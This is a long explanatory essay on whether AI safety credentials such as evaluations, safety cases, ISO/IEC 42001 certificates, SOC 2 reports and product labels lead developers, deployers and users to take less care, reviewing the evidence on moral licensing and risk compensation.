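# Do safety credentials lead AI developers and deployers to take more risk?

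## What is an AI safety credential, and how could it lead to less caution?

A safety credential is any recorded finding that a system or an organisation met a safety requirement, such as a passed test, a supplier's certificate, an accepted argument that a model is safe enough to release, or a label on a product page. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and the businesses that build on their systems, hold a growing number of these credentials. Credentials exist mostly because outsiders cannot see what insiders can. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system cannot inspect how the maker trained it. Certification narrows this information gap, as Schuett explained in *AI Certification* (2021), and gives firms a reason to improve, since customers can then reward the improvement.

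A safety credential may make people less careful. A developer whose model has passed a safety test may put less work into further testing. A business may stop reviewing the output of a certified system, and a user may stop reading it closely. If people take much less care, they could end up less safe than they would be without the credential. Several processes could produce that result, including some unrelated to the credential.

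### The kinds of credential

The most familiar credential at the leading AI laboratories is a passed evaluation. An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as helping someone write working malware, or what it tends to do, such as deceiving its users. Developers run these tests themselves and sometimes let in outsiders, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessment as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, they mainly tested models rather than the organisations behind them, and companies frequently updated a system without giving anyone the access needed to reassess it. The paper gives a sample conclusion for a limited audit, in which three weeks of testing through the developer's programming interface produced no evidence that the system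 could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator with more time, or with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, might have found such evidence. Even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, and a regulator, an auditor or the developer's own management accepts it. Evaluation results usually supply part of the evidence, but the argument also has to cover the safeguards and the people who operate them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the second, auditors spend several months verifying most or all of a company's safety case, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars or more, but still assume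 that the company is not actively deceiving them. A safety case no longer holds if one of its premises stops being true, for instance when a chatbot that management approved for answering customers' questions is later allowed to issue refunds.

A management-system certificate concerns an organisation's procedures. The main one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO, 2023). It sets requirements for the policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation manages its AI work. Organisations of any size can adopt it, and by design it gives no specific guidance on management processes. External certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO, which neither monitors nor endorses their work, according to its *How much does a certification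 cost?*. ISO also notes that these bodies can choose whether to seek accreditation, an independent check on their competence. DQS, one such body, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a particular product is safe. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the European Union's AI Act, which addresses the safety of individual systems as products. A company can therefore keep its certificate long after it has replaced every model it had at the first audit.

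Security attestations predate the AI boom and are more common than AI-specific ones. ISO 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001 and works in much the same way. SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. A certified public accountant reports on a company's controls, the routines that protect its data. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains management's assertion about those controls and the accountant's opinion of that assertion, along with the tests and their results if the engagement covers how well the controls operated. TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* explains that a Type 1 report covers a single point in time, while a Type 2 report covers a period of operation.

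McKenzie's *Delve into compliance theatre* describes a SOC 2 audit in which the auditor asks how many employees left during the period, picks several of them, and asks when the company recovered each person's laptop. McKenzie calls the standard a very low bar for routine competence, and says its designers intended this because the same framework has to cover companies that face quite different dangers, such as a cryptocurrency firm and a document-hosting service. A SOC 2 report is good evidence about laptops up to the end of the audit period, but hardly any evidence about whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

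A product label summarizes a few properties of one model so that a non-expert can read them at a glance. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners prototype labels for two image-recognition models, modelled on the EU's energy labels. The labels covered predictive quality and resource use rather than safety, but a safety label would take the same form. Interviewees disagreed about whether the maker or a third party should issue the labels. One praised the label for letting him decide immediately and save a lot of time. Labels are meant to save time this way, but doing so also slightly reduces scrutiny. A label loses its value when the maker changes the model, or when a buyer uses the model on material unlike the test data.

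The most basic of these credentials is a completed checklist, which the holder often issues to itself. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a firm lists the required controls, records how it met each one or why it did not, and gives the document to business partners. Normally nobody reviews it, according to McKenzie, who once served as a HIPAA compliance officer. He had to lock himself in a room to "train" himself, then sign a form saying he had done so. He also had to encrypt the server's disks and keep patients' data out of the log files. The same document recorded all of these steps, and a reader would struggle to tell which ones protected patients' data.

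### What precaution means for each party

Precaution is effort or restraint that lowers expected harm. A developer's precautions include further testing before release, stronger safeguards, monitoring after release, and releasing later or to fewer customers. A deployer, a business that uses someone else's model, takes precautions by testing the system on its own cases, limiting what the system may do unsupervised, and keeping a human reviewer for consequential decisions. A user's precautions are mostly checks, such as reading the draft, opening the cited document, or asking a professional before acting on advice.

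A safety credential often makes people other than its holder less careful. A developer may pay for an audit and stay just as careful, while thousands of its customers read the result and do less checking of their own. A study of the developer alone would miss this effect.

### Four ways a credential could reduce care

If a company's software for drafting clinic letters passes an outside evaluation, people at the company could become less careful through moral licensing, the proposed tendency to behave worse after behaving well. Psychologists offer two explanations for this tendency. One is that good deeds earn "moral credits" that later bad deeds use up. The other is that a good record provides "moral credentials" that make a doubtful later act look innocent. Psychologists also disagree about how real the effect is. If it operates here, it should affect the people who did the good deed, such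 as the manager who pushed for the evaluation, even if they don't believe the software has become safer. They could also become less careful in matters unrelated to the evaluation, such as handling patients' data. A clinician who only reads about the result has done no good deed, so moral licensing should not affect them. The idea is harder to apply to companies than to individuals, because the team that earns the credential may have no say over the next release.

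In risk compensation, people who feel better protected accept more risk, giving up some of the added safety for speed or convenience. If a safety credential reduces caution in this way, the clinician should respond as readily as the manager, and both should become less careful mainly about the hazard that the evaluation covered. The effect should also grow with how much protection people perceive. *False Sense of Security* (2018), a column by a risk-communication consultant, argues that every precaution people know about also signals that they are now safer, so only a secret precaution could leave everyone's sense of security unchanged.

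False assurance is confidence in safety that exceeds what the evidence supports. It always involves an error, whereas risk compensation can occur even among people who understand the risk perfectly. For example, a clinician who sees "independently evaluated" might suppose that someone has verified the drug doses, when the evaluators tested only whether the system leaked patients' names. If false assurance is the cause of reduced caution, people should become careful again once they learn what the credential covers, and the damage should be worst where a credential is narrow or out of date. *False Sense of Security* also describes the opposite error, in which people underestimate how well a precaution works and stay more anxious than they need to be.

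The same column reports a suggestive case from health care. In a 2017 survey of health workers who had come down with a flu-like illness, 45% of those with a flu vaccination had gone to work anyway, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. The survey's investigators suggested that vaccinated staff thought they were unlikely to have flu or to pass it on. That may be right, but the two groups could also have differed in other ways. Staff who accept a vaccine could be more reluctant to miss a shift, in which case they would have gone to work even without being vaccinated.

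Moral hazard occurs when a person takes less care because someone else bears part of the cost of harm. A credential produces it only if the credential moves costs to someone else, through a contract, an insurance policy or a legal rule that limits liability. Audits could plausibly do this. Brundage and colleagues expect them to help businesses show that they took reasonable care, and expect insurers to offer better terms to firms that build on audited models. Moral hazard should grow with the share of the loss that others bear, and there should be none if the credential holder still pays for everything. Since moral hazard doesn't require a good feeling or a mistaken belief, telling people the true risk would not cure it.

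Safety credentials could also lead to more caution. People who take one precaution often take more, partly because the same concern drives both and partly because they like to be consistent. In an example from *False Sense of Security*, someone who buys a burglar alarm is more likely to lock the windows. Similarly, an AI company's staff might look harder for faults after a demanding audit. So theory alone does not establish whether credentials increase or reduce caution.

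### How a safer system can let more errors through

Some loss of care does not cancel a safety gain. What matters is the offset, the share of the gain that is lost because people take less care. Suppose that a system makes an error in 10% of its outputs and that its users check 80% of them, chosen at random. If every check catches the error, the errors that get through are those in the unchecked fifth:

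10% × (1 − 0.80) = 2% of all outputs.

The developer improves the system, its error rate falls to 6%, and it earns a certificate. If users had kept checking 80% of outputs, uncaught errors would have fallen to 1.2% of outputs. Instead, they cut their checking to 50%, so the figure is 6% × 0.50 = 3%. That is 50% more uncaught errors than before the improvement, even though the system makes fewer errors.

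Users break even when they check two thirds of outputs, because 6% × (1 − 2/3) equals the original 2%. If they check less than that, the whole gain is lost.

| Share of outputs checked | Uncaught errors after the improvement | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 75% | 1.5% | 38% |
| 67% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 225% |

Tired people miss errors, so the assumption of perfect checks makes the result look worse than it often would be. Checking less does less harm when each check catches fewer errors. If each check catches 80% of the errors it meets, users can cut their checking to 50% of outputs before they lose the gain. If each check catches only half, they could stop checking altogether, and 6% of outputs would be wrong and uncaught both before and after.

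Checking less is not always a mistake, even when more errors get through. At an error rate of 10%, a user finds one error for every ten checks. At 6%, finding one takes about seventeen. Suppose a missed error does as much damage as losing the time that twelve checks take. Checking is then worthwhile at 10% but not at 6%, so a user who stops after the improvement has a good reason and can use the time for something that matters more. For a drug dose, where one missed error may outweigh the time taken by thousands of checks, the same improvement doesn't justify checking less.

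That defence holds only if users know roughly what the error rate is, which they don't under false assurance, and take into account all the harm a missed error would cause, which they don't under moral hazard. If a clinic saves staff time by skipping checks while its patients bear the consequences, the clinic's own savings don't show that skipping the checks was justified.

### Accidents, selection and fraud

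A serious accident at a company with a full set of certificates is very weak evidence that the certificates made it careless. If 90 of 100 firms hold a certificate that halves the yearly chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, the certified firms will average 4.5 accidents a year and the other ten will average one. More than four in five accidents will then happen at certified firms, even though the certificate reduces accidents. The accident may also have arisen from something the credential never covered, as when a firm with a sound SOC 2 report releases a model that encourages self-harm.

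A better comparison would be between accident rates at certified firms and at other firms, but firms choose whether to seek credentials, so the two groups may already differ. A careful firm can pass an audit at little expense, but a careless one may want the credential more, particularly if a lax auditor sells it. Brundage and colleagues warn of a market in which responsible developers pay for real safety work while less cautious rivals spend less and make similar claims. Often the decision to seek a credential has little to do with safety. Large customers demand SOC 2 reports from all their suppliers, who demand them from their own suppliers, so by McKenzie's account a start-up can be asked for one over a $15,000 pilot project. Having the report may mainly show that a firm sells to other businesses. Even if certified firms are found to be careless, they may have been just as careless before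 certification.

A credential can be unsound from the start. In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that uses AI to automate compliance work, of producing fake compliance reports and relying on auditors that were fronts for certification mills. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders call the accusations fabricated and the evidence cherry-picked. McKenzie, whose podcast has carried advertisements for a possible competitor, finds the claims credible. AICPA, the accountants' institute, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against a compliance vendor it does not name.

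Even if the allegations are true, they would not be a case of moral licensing, because a fake report brings no safety gain to offset. A client that bought one in good faith and then dropped its own security reviews would be a victim of false assurance, while one that knew the report was fake would be a party to the fraud. Better policing of auditors deals with fake reports, but it would do nothing about staff who become less careful after an honest audit.

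### The comparison that would settle the matter

To learn whether a credential itself reduces care, an investigator needs to compare the same actor's precautions with and without the credential, at the same level of actual safety. This is quite feasible for users. An investigator could build two versions of a system, one wrong 10% of the time and the other 6%, show a certificate to a random half of each version's users, and count how many outputs people check. If the certificate lowers checking from 80% to 50% on the 10% version, uncaught errors rise from 2% to 5% of outputs, and the certificate caused all of the increase. If users of the 6% version also check only 50% of outputs without seeing a certificate, they are responding to their own experience of fewer mistakes. Giving some users a plain account of what the certificate covers would then help separate false assurance from risk compensation.

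Any loss of caution has to be measured by what people do, because what they say about trust can be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a flattering AI system that carried either no label or one of three warnings. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the system slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people. A certificate pushes trust up rather than down, but a questionnaire could be just as misleading about its effect. The subtitle of *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) raises the reverse possibility, that a proof of correctness might not change investors' stated trust but still change what they do with their money.

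Companies are much harder to study because nobody assigns safety certificates to AI developers at random, and the work of earning one usually also changes how safe the firm is. The closest substitutes for random assignment are to compare firms that narrowly passed with firms that narrowly failed, or similar firms that were audited at different times for reasons unrelated to their safety. Comparing one firm before and after certification is not enough, because a company that spent six months preparing for an audit would probably ease off afterwards even if it had failed.

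## Does having done good make people behave worse?

Since 2001, psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on moral licensing, mostly by having people do or recall something good and then giving them a chance to behave worse. Early results suggested a modest, reliable effect, but larger studies have mostly failed to find it. The main exception is when people know that others are watching, which could matter for a credential that a company displays publicly.

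### The original experiments

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. In one, 202 students took a survey on campus. The first group began by marking five statements about "most women" as right or wrong, for instance that most women need a man to protect them. The second group marked versions about "some women", which are harder to reject. The first group rejected 4.15 of the five on average and the second 2.49. A third group skipped the statements. All the students then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to tour building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured men.

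Students in the "most" group, who had rejected the most sexist claims, favoured men the most, averaging 4.8, against 4.3 in the "some" group and 4.5 among those who saw no statements. The difference came entirely from the men, who averaged 5.1 in the "most" group and 4.4 or 4.6 in the others. The women's answers varied little between groups. Monin and Miller suspected that the statements had insulted the women instead of reassuring them. To test whether just reading sexist claims makes people more sexist, they had another 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were without judging them right or wrong. This had no effect on the men's later answers.

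The hiring experiment used a good deed closer to ordinary working life. Another 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job, one of whom was plainly the strongest. For about half of the students, the strongest applicant was a white woman or a Black man, and for the rest he was a white man. More than 83% chose the strongest applicant. The students then judged either the cement job or a post in a small-town police force whose officers told racist jokes. Those whose strongest applicant had been a woman or a Black man more strongly favoured a man for the cement job or a white officer for the police post (4.8 against 4.4), and this time the effect was as large among women as among men.

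Monin and Miller point out that choosing a candidate who is far better than the others is poor evidence that someone is unprejudiced, because rejecting that candidate would have been self-defeating. The students still acted as though their choice had shown they were unprejudiced. An AI company could likewise read too much into passing a safety test that any competent developer would pass.

The students may only have wanted to look good to the experimenter, who saw both answers, so Monin and Miller ran the police version again with 30 students. For some of them, a second experimenter came in after the consulting task and handed out the police question, so they believed that whoever read their second answer would not know about the first. These students favoured a white officer about as much (4.8) as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), and more than students who had not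 had a Black star candidate to pick (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that a good record works at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. But the two-experimenter group had only nine students, far too few to show that the audience makes no difference.

### Credits and credentials

People use up moral credits, but they can rely on the same moral credential repeatedly. For example, a manager who has just hired a woman and prefers a man for the next job can point to the earlier hire when she tells herself or others that her reasons are sound, and she can do so again next month.

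The credit and credential accounts differ most over plain wrongdoing. Enough credit should make people feel entitled to a flagrant offence as well as a doubtful one, whereas a credential should help only if the act can be read as innocent. Monin and Miller went further and expected a good record to restrain people from unmistakably sexist acts. They compared this with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Someone who helps only when it's easy looks uncommitted, so refusing the harder request discredits the earlier good deed.

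A safety certificate is more like a moral credential than a moral credit, because it stays valid for its whole term however often people rely on it, and it affects how they interpret doubtful decisions. If a team skips the last round of tests on a model update, this looks like haste at an uncertified company but can pass for expert judgement at a certified one. A certificate would not make it look innocent to release a model that had just failed its tests. Moral credits better describe a team that feels it has earned an easier quarter after months of audit work, and in that case the effect should fade once the team has rested.

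The comparison is loose, because a certificate is also a label attached by an outsider, and Monin and Miller did not test labels. They thought a label might license people to behave worse, but they also cited research in which people became more helpful after being called helpful. Their experiments also did not test the central claim of the credentials account. Ethan Meyers objected in *Revisiting moral licensing*, a review published with Chambers (2023), that they had measured only people's willingness to state a preference, and not whether anyone interpreted that preference differently.

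### How small studies made the effect look large

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.31 means that a random person who has just done good will behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) pooled 106 effects and estimated d = 0.32.

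Most of the studies behind these averages were too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

n per group = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of d = 0.31 therefore requires 163 people per group. The studies that Blanken and colleagues pooled had 81 participants on average, or about 40 per group. An experiment of that size has a 28% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31.

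Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 40 people per group, a difference must reach about d = 0.44 to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, a true effect of 0.31 will tend to appear in print as 0.44 or more, and some studies will report effects that large when there is no true effect. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, and urged researchers to recruit many more participants.

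### Repeating the experiments

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported in 2009 that writing a story about oneself with flattering words, such as "caring", made people less generous afterwards. Each group had 14 to 17 people. The difference from people who used neutral words was about d = 0.6, but the margins of error included zero. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the work in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), with 105 and then 150 students in the Netherlands, and finally with 940 Americans online. They did not find the effect in any of the three studies, and pooling their results with the originals gave d = 0.07. Roughly half of their participants had ignored the instruction to write about themselves, but the effect was also absent among those who followed it.

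One task in these studies resembles a safety decision. Participants imagined managing a factory in an industry whose members had agreed to run costly filters against toxic gases 60% of the time, and they chose how much of the time to run their own. In the original experiment, participants who had first written about their own good qualities ran the filters less. The replications, with 150 students and 940 Americans, did not find this effect.

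Monin and Miller's experiment with sexist statements replicated more successfully. Many Labs 3, a project in which many research groups repeated the same studies, found a licensing effect, but it was only d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*).

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 Americans in *Licensing via Credentials* and did not reproduce the original result. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the data were collected. In the police scenario the effect was close to zero (d = 0.02 to 0.08). In the cement scenario it reversed (d = −0.38 to −0.50), and people who had been able to pick a woman were less inclined to favour a man for the next job. Changes in attitudes to women and work since 2001 might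 explain some of the reversal, but they would not explain the near-zero effect in the police scenario.

A single replication may happen to test an unrepresentative study. To avoid this, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies from the literature at random. They began with 224 articles, kept the experiments they could run online, and assigned one to each of 22 doctoral students. The students registered their plans in advance and recruited 2.5 times as many people as the original researchers had. Of the original findings, 73% had shown licensing. In the replications, 8% did, including one result that only approached statistical significance. Another 20% showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and 72% showed neither. If the replications measured the effects correctly, the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting the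 effect it tested for.

### Correcting for the missing studies

The pooled figure of about 0.3 could still be roughly right if failed experiments had reached the meta-analyses as often as successful ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tested this on Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's data, which included one study's effect of about 0.5 twice, wrongly entered as 3.2 and 3.5. After they removed errors and overlapping results, 76 effects remained, averaging d = 0.27. They then used two methods to estimate what the average would have been without publication bias.

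One method, PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that small studies are less precise. Without publication bias, their results should scatter more widely than those of large studies, but around the same average. If small studies with weak results go missing, the small studies that remain will show larger effects. The method fits a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and then reads off the prediction for a study so large that its standard error is zero. Kuper and Bott's line was:

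predicted d = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

A study with 40 people per group has a standard error of about 0.22, so the line predicts an effect of 0.25, close to the uncorrected average. For a perfectly precise study, it predicts −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16. If that prediction had differed significantly from zero, the next step would have been a second fit using the squared standard error, known as PEESE.

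The other method, a three-parameter selection model, is based on which results were significant. It jointly estimates the average effect, how much true effects vary between studies, and how likely a non-significant result is to be published. If non-significant results seem to be missing, the model gives more weight to those that were published. This correction reduced the average effect to d = 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

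The two answers differ because each method can go wrong. PET-PEESE can correct too much, especially if researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. The selection model assumed that a result becomes easier to publish once it passes the conventional 5% threshold, but some licensing papers had treated weaker results as support. When Kuper and Bott loosened the threshold to allow for this, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or less, though they had not planned that analysis. Both intervals include values from 0.06 to 0.16, and Many Labs 3 measured 0.15 in 3,134 people. I would therefore bet on a small average effect rather than on zero or 0.3.

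Even at d = 0.18, an experiment needs 485 people per group, about twelve times as many as the average pooled study had.

### Which bad behaviour?

Licensing may be stronger under some conditions than the average suggests. The earlier meta-analyses were poorly suited to finding those conditions because they included experiments only when the original researchers had predicted licensing. They excluded similar experiments by researchers who expected one good deed to lead to another. Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds and pooled 217 effects from 31,242 participants.

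They found reliable licensing only in studies that measured harmful acts, such as cheating (g = 0.25). Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected slightly downward for small-sample bias. With 40 people per group the correction is about 1%, so the two can be read as the same. In studies that measured good acts, such as donating to charity, a previous good deed did not reliably lead people to do less. In foot-in-the-door studies with charitable requests, it led them to do more (g = −0.44, where the minus sign means the opposite of licensing).

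Ferguson and colleagues found licensing for harmful acts, but their results give little reason to expect it when people merely do less good. Most precautions are good acts that take effort, so a developer who drops a round of testing is doing less good, while one who conceals a known fault from a customer is doing harm. The boundary is not always clear, since releasing a barely tested model can count as too little testing or as a reckless act. Ferguson and colleagues also say that current theories do not readily explain the pattern, so relying heavily on it would be rash.

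### Licensing in front of an audience

All of Donnelly and colleagues' replications took place online, as did Xiao and colleagues' study and the largest attempt to repeat Sachdeva's work. Online participants usually sit alone and answer to nobody they will ever meet. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, argue that this lack of observation explains many of the failed replications. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those with an observer to those without. Before any correction for publication bias, the effect was g = 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not.

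Robust Bayesian meta-analysis adjusts for publication bias by averaging over many models of how studies go missing, giving more weight to the models that fit the data better. After this adjustment, the effect was g = 0.51 for observed participants and −0.01 for unobserved ones. If we randomly pick one observed person who has done good and one who has not, the first will behave worse about 64% of the time. For unobserved people, the figure is about 50%.

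The method also gives a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data from observed participants were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it does not, while the data from unobserved participants favored no licensing by about the same factor. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence moderate in both cases.

Their explanation is reputational. People behave well partly because others will think less of them if they don't. Someone who has seen a person do good has a reason to excuse a later lapse, so the lapse harms that person's reputation less. If nobody is watching, there is no reputation to protect, and the earlier good deed makes no difference. On this view, licensing mostly reflects a fairly accurate sense of what other people will forgive, and a private feeling of virtue matters less. However, Rotella and colleagues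 describe the evidence on private motives as inconclusive.

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms that could lead an audience to forgive. The audience might feel that the person has earned some slack (a credit), or it might interpret the later act more kindly (a credential). If kinder interpretations explain the effect, licensing should be weaker for acts that are plainly bad. Rotella and colleagues preregistered that prediction, but found that ambiguity made no difference. This counts against the credentials account as Monin and Miller stated it. It also weakens the idea that a good record could excuse only doubtful decisions, though few laboratory tasks tempt anyone to do something flagrant.

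#### How much weight the finding can bear

The comparison is between different experiments, which weren't randomly assigned to have an observer. Those with an observer probably differ from the others in many ways, such as setting, task and sample size, and any of these could produce part of the gap. Experiments that vary the audience directly are better evidence, but there are few of them. Ferguson and colleagues cite one in which licensing depended on whether the good deed was public, and another in which it depended on whether the later act was public. By contrast, Monin and Miller's test with two experimenters found licensing even though the person reading the second answer didn't know about the good deed, but this is weak evidence because the crucial group had only nine students.

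The students in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* seem to have been observed, since they were in a laboratory and, in the donation study, expected an e-mail from the experimenter about their pledge. They still showed no licensing. However, with about 35 people per group, the donation study had little better than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.51.

Estimates like these also depend on the method. *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #726* explains that Xiao and colleagues had to revise their summary of an earlier version of the Rotella analysis because an update had dropped some statistics and changed the approach. The figure of −0.01 for unobserved people is easier to trust because it agrees with large online replications by other teams. The 0.51 needs a similar check, in a preregistered study with a few hundred people and a real audience.

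#### Does a public certificate fit?

A public certificate is a good deed that others can see, since the company posts it on its website for customers, regulators and rivals to find. The later lapse is harder to fit into the reputational account, because outsiders rarely see an AI company's precautions. A customer cannot tell whether the developer ran 200 tests or 2,000 before the latest update. If no outsider would have noticed the missing tests, then concern for the company's reputation was not what kept the team testing, and the certificate could not have reduced testing by easing that concern.

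The reputational account fits better when outsiders can see the decision. A company might release a model earlier than it had promised, refuse an outside evaluator's request for more access, or open a restricted feature to everyone. Each invites criticism, and a certified company can hope for a milder reaction. If this account is right, a public certificate should reduce a company's caution more in decisions outsiders can see than in those they can't. Risk compensation and false assurance would reduce caution in both, because a person who believes the system is safe has less reason to test it, whether or not anyone is looking.

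Within the company, the audience is managers and colleagues, who see much more than outsiders do. They know who led the audit, and they hear when someone suggests skipping a test. The person who led the audit may find it easier to suggest this than a newcomer would. This could happen even if the company never published the certificate.

Publicity also attracts scrutiny. A company that advertises its safety certificate and then causes an accident may look hypocritical, and fear of that could keep it careful. We can learn little from laboratory experiments about how strong this fear would be, because a student who favours a man for an imaginary cement job faces no consequences after the session, whereas a company must keep dealing with the same customers.

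### From a cement factory to an engineering team

In most of these experiments, one person does or recalls something good and, minutes later, makes a small or hypothetical choice alone. An engineering team, by contrast, earns a certificate over months and then makes hundreds of decisions about precautions, often as a group and under deadlines, and faces the consequences. Few of those decisions feel like moral choices at the time. An engineer who cuts a test suite from six hours to two is usually thinking about the schedule, and may feel no guilt that a good record could relieve.

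Earning a safety credential can also differ from the good deeds studied in licensing experiments. Blanken and colleagues list experiments in which licensing was stronger when people had chosen the good deed freely or had no outside incentive for it. Donnelly and colleagues cite another in which good deeds that cost nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led people to keep behaving well. A start-up that buys a SOC 2 report because a customer insists on one has hardly done a good deed, and its staff may not feel virtuous about it. Licensing is more likely in a manager who argued for a voluntary outside evaluation, although the evaluation may have been costly enough to make her more committed. Most findings in this literature failed to replicate, so these patterns only suggest where to look for licensing.

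If people take licence from what others have done, a certificate earned by one team could license the people who decide on the next release. *Taking Close Others' Environmental Behavior Into Account When Striking the Moral Balance?* (Meijers, Noordewier and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of this for the environmental behaviour of people close to the participants. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which a close friend's choice of a minority candidate was enough to produce licensing. A compliance department is much less close than a friend, so these findings may not carry over to AI companies. Research on corporate social responsibility looks for licensing in whole companies, where it is even harder to tell who did the good deed.

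Experiments on conflicts of interest come closer to certification, because disclosure, like an audit, is a formal step that shows good faith. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more corrupt advice than those who did not, and Blanken and colleagues count this as moral licensing. But the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected listeners who knew about the conflict to discount their advice, rather than because disclosure made them feel moral.

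A credential can also precede a risky decision without causing it. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to establish that they were not racist. A company that plans an aggressive release might likewise seek a safety certificate beforehand. An observer might then suspect licensing, even though the company had decided to take the risk before it applied for the certificate.

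## Does added protection lead people to take more risk?

People who feel better protected sometimes take more risk, whether or not they have done anything good first. Researchers have studied this longest on roads, where the extra risk-taking is usually too small to cancel the protection. AI developers could respond more strongly than drivers and cyclists do, because they compete with one another, set their own pace and gain a great deal by going faster.

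### Peltzman's drivers and Wilde's thermostat

In the 1960s the US government began to require safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without it. The economist Sam Peltzman objected in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that these studies assumed people would go on driving as before. He reasoned that drivers care about both speed and safety, so they would be expected to drive faster when equipment makes crashes less deadly.

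Peltzman studied rules about what safety equipment carmakers had to install. He worked out how road deaths had varied with other factors up to 1965, projected the pattern forward, and found that deaths under the new rules were about as high as projected. He concluded that the rules' expected benefit was virtually all offset, partly because of how people drove and partly because buyers would have chosen some of the equipment anyway. The yearly figures suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians had died, though other comparisons in the paper did not show this shift. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on AI agents, wrongly describes his finding as a partial offset from seat-belt laws.

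Peltzman's result depends heavily on the projection. Anything that pushed deaths up after 1965 but was missing from his equation would look like careless driving. Graham and Garber showed in 1984 that the finding changed with the form of the equation.

Safety equipment still saves lives if riskier driving offsets only part of its protection. If the offset is complete, the equipment saves no lives overall, though drivers have shorter trips, and if the offset is larger still, deaths rise. Even a small offset may leave pedestrians worse off while total deaths fall, since they face faster cars and have no seat belts.

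The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in his 1982 theory of risk homeostasis. In this theory, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to keep to it. They would therefore fully offset added protection by taking more risk, and protection would lower accidents in the long run only if it also changed the target. His best-known evidence is that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also turned more sharply and kept less accurately to their lanes.

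American road deaths fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1966 to about 11 in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. A defender of Wilde could reply that the target itself fell, but if the target can be adjusted after the fact, the theory can fit any outcome.

### Seat belts, helmets and masks

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, which gave researchers a better test than Peltzman had. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared belt use and deaths across the states over those years. If belts made drivers more careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, since belts don't protect them. They found no significant evidence of this. Belts saved lives overall, though markedly fewer than the government's road-safety agency had estimated.

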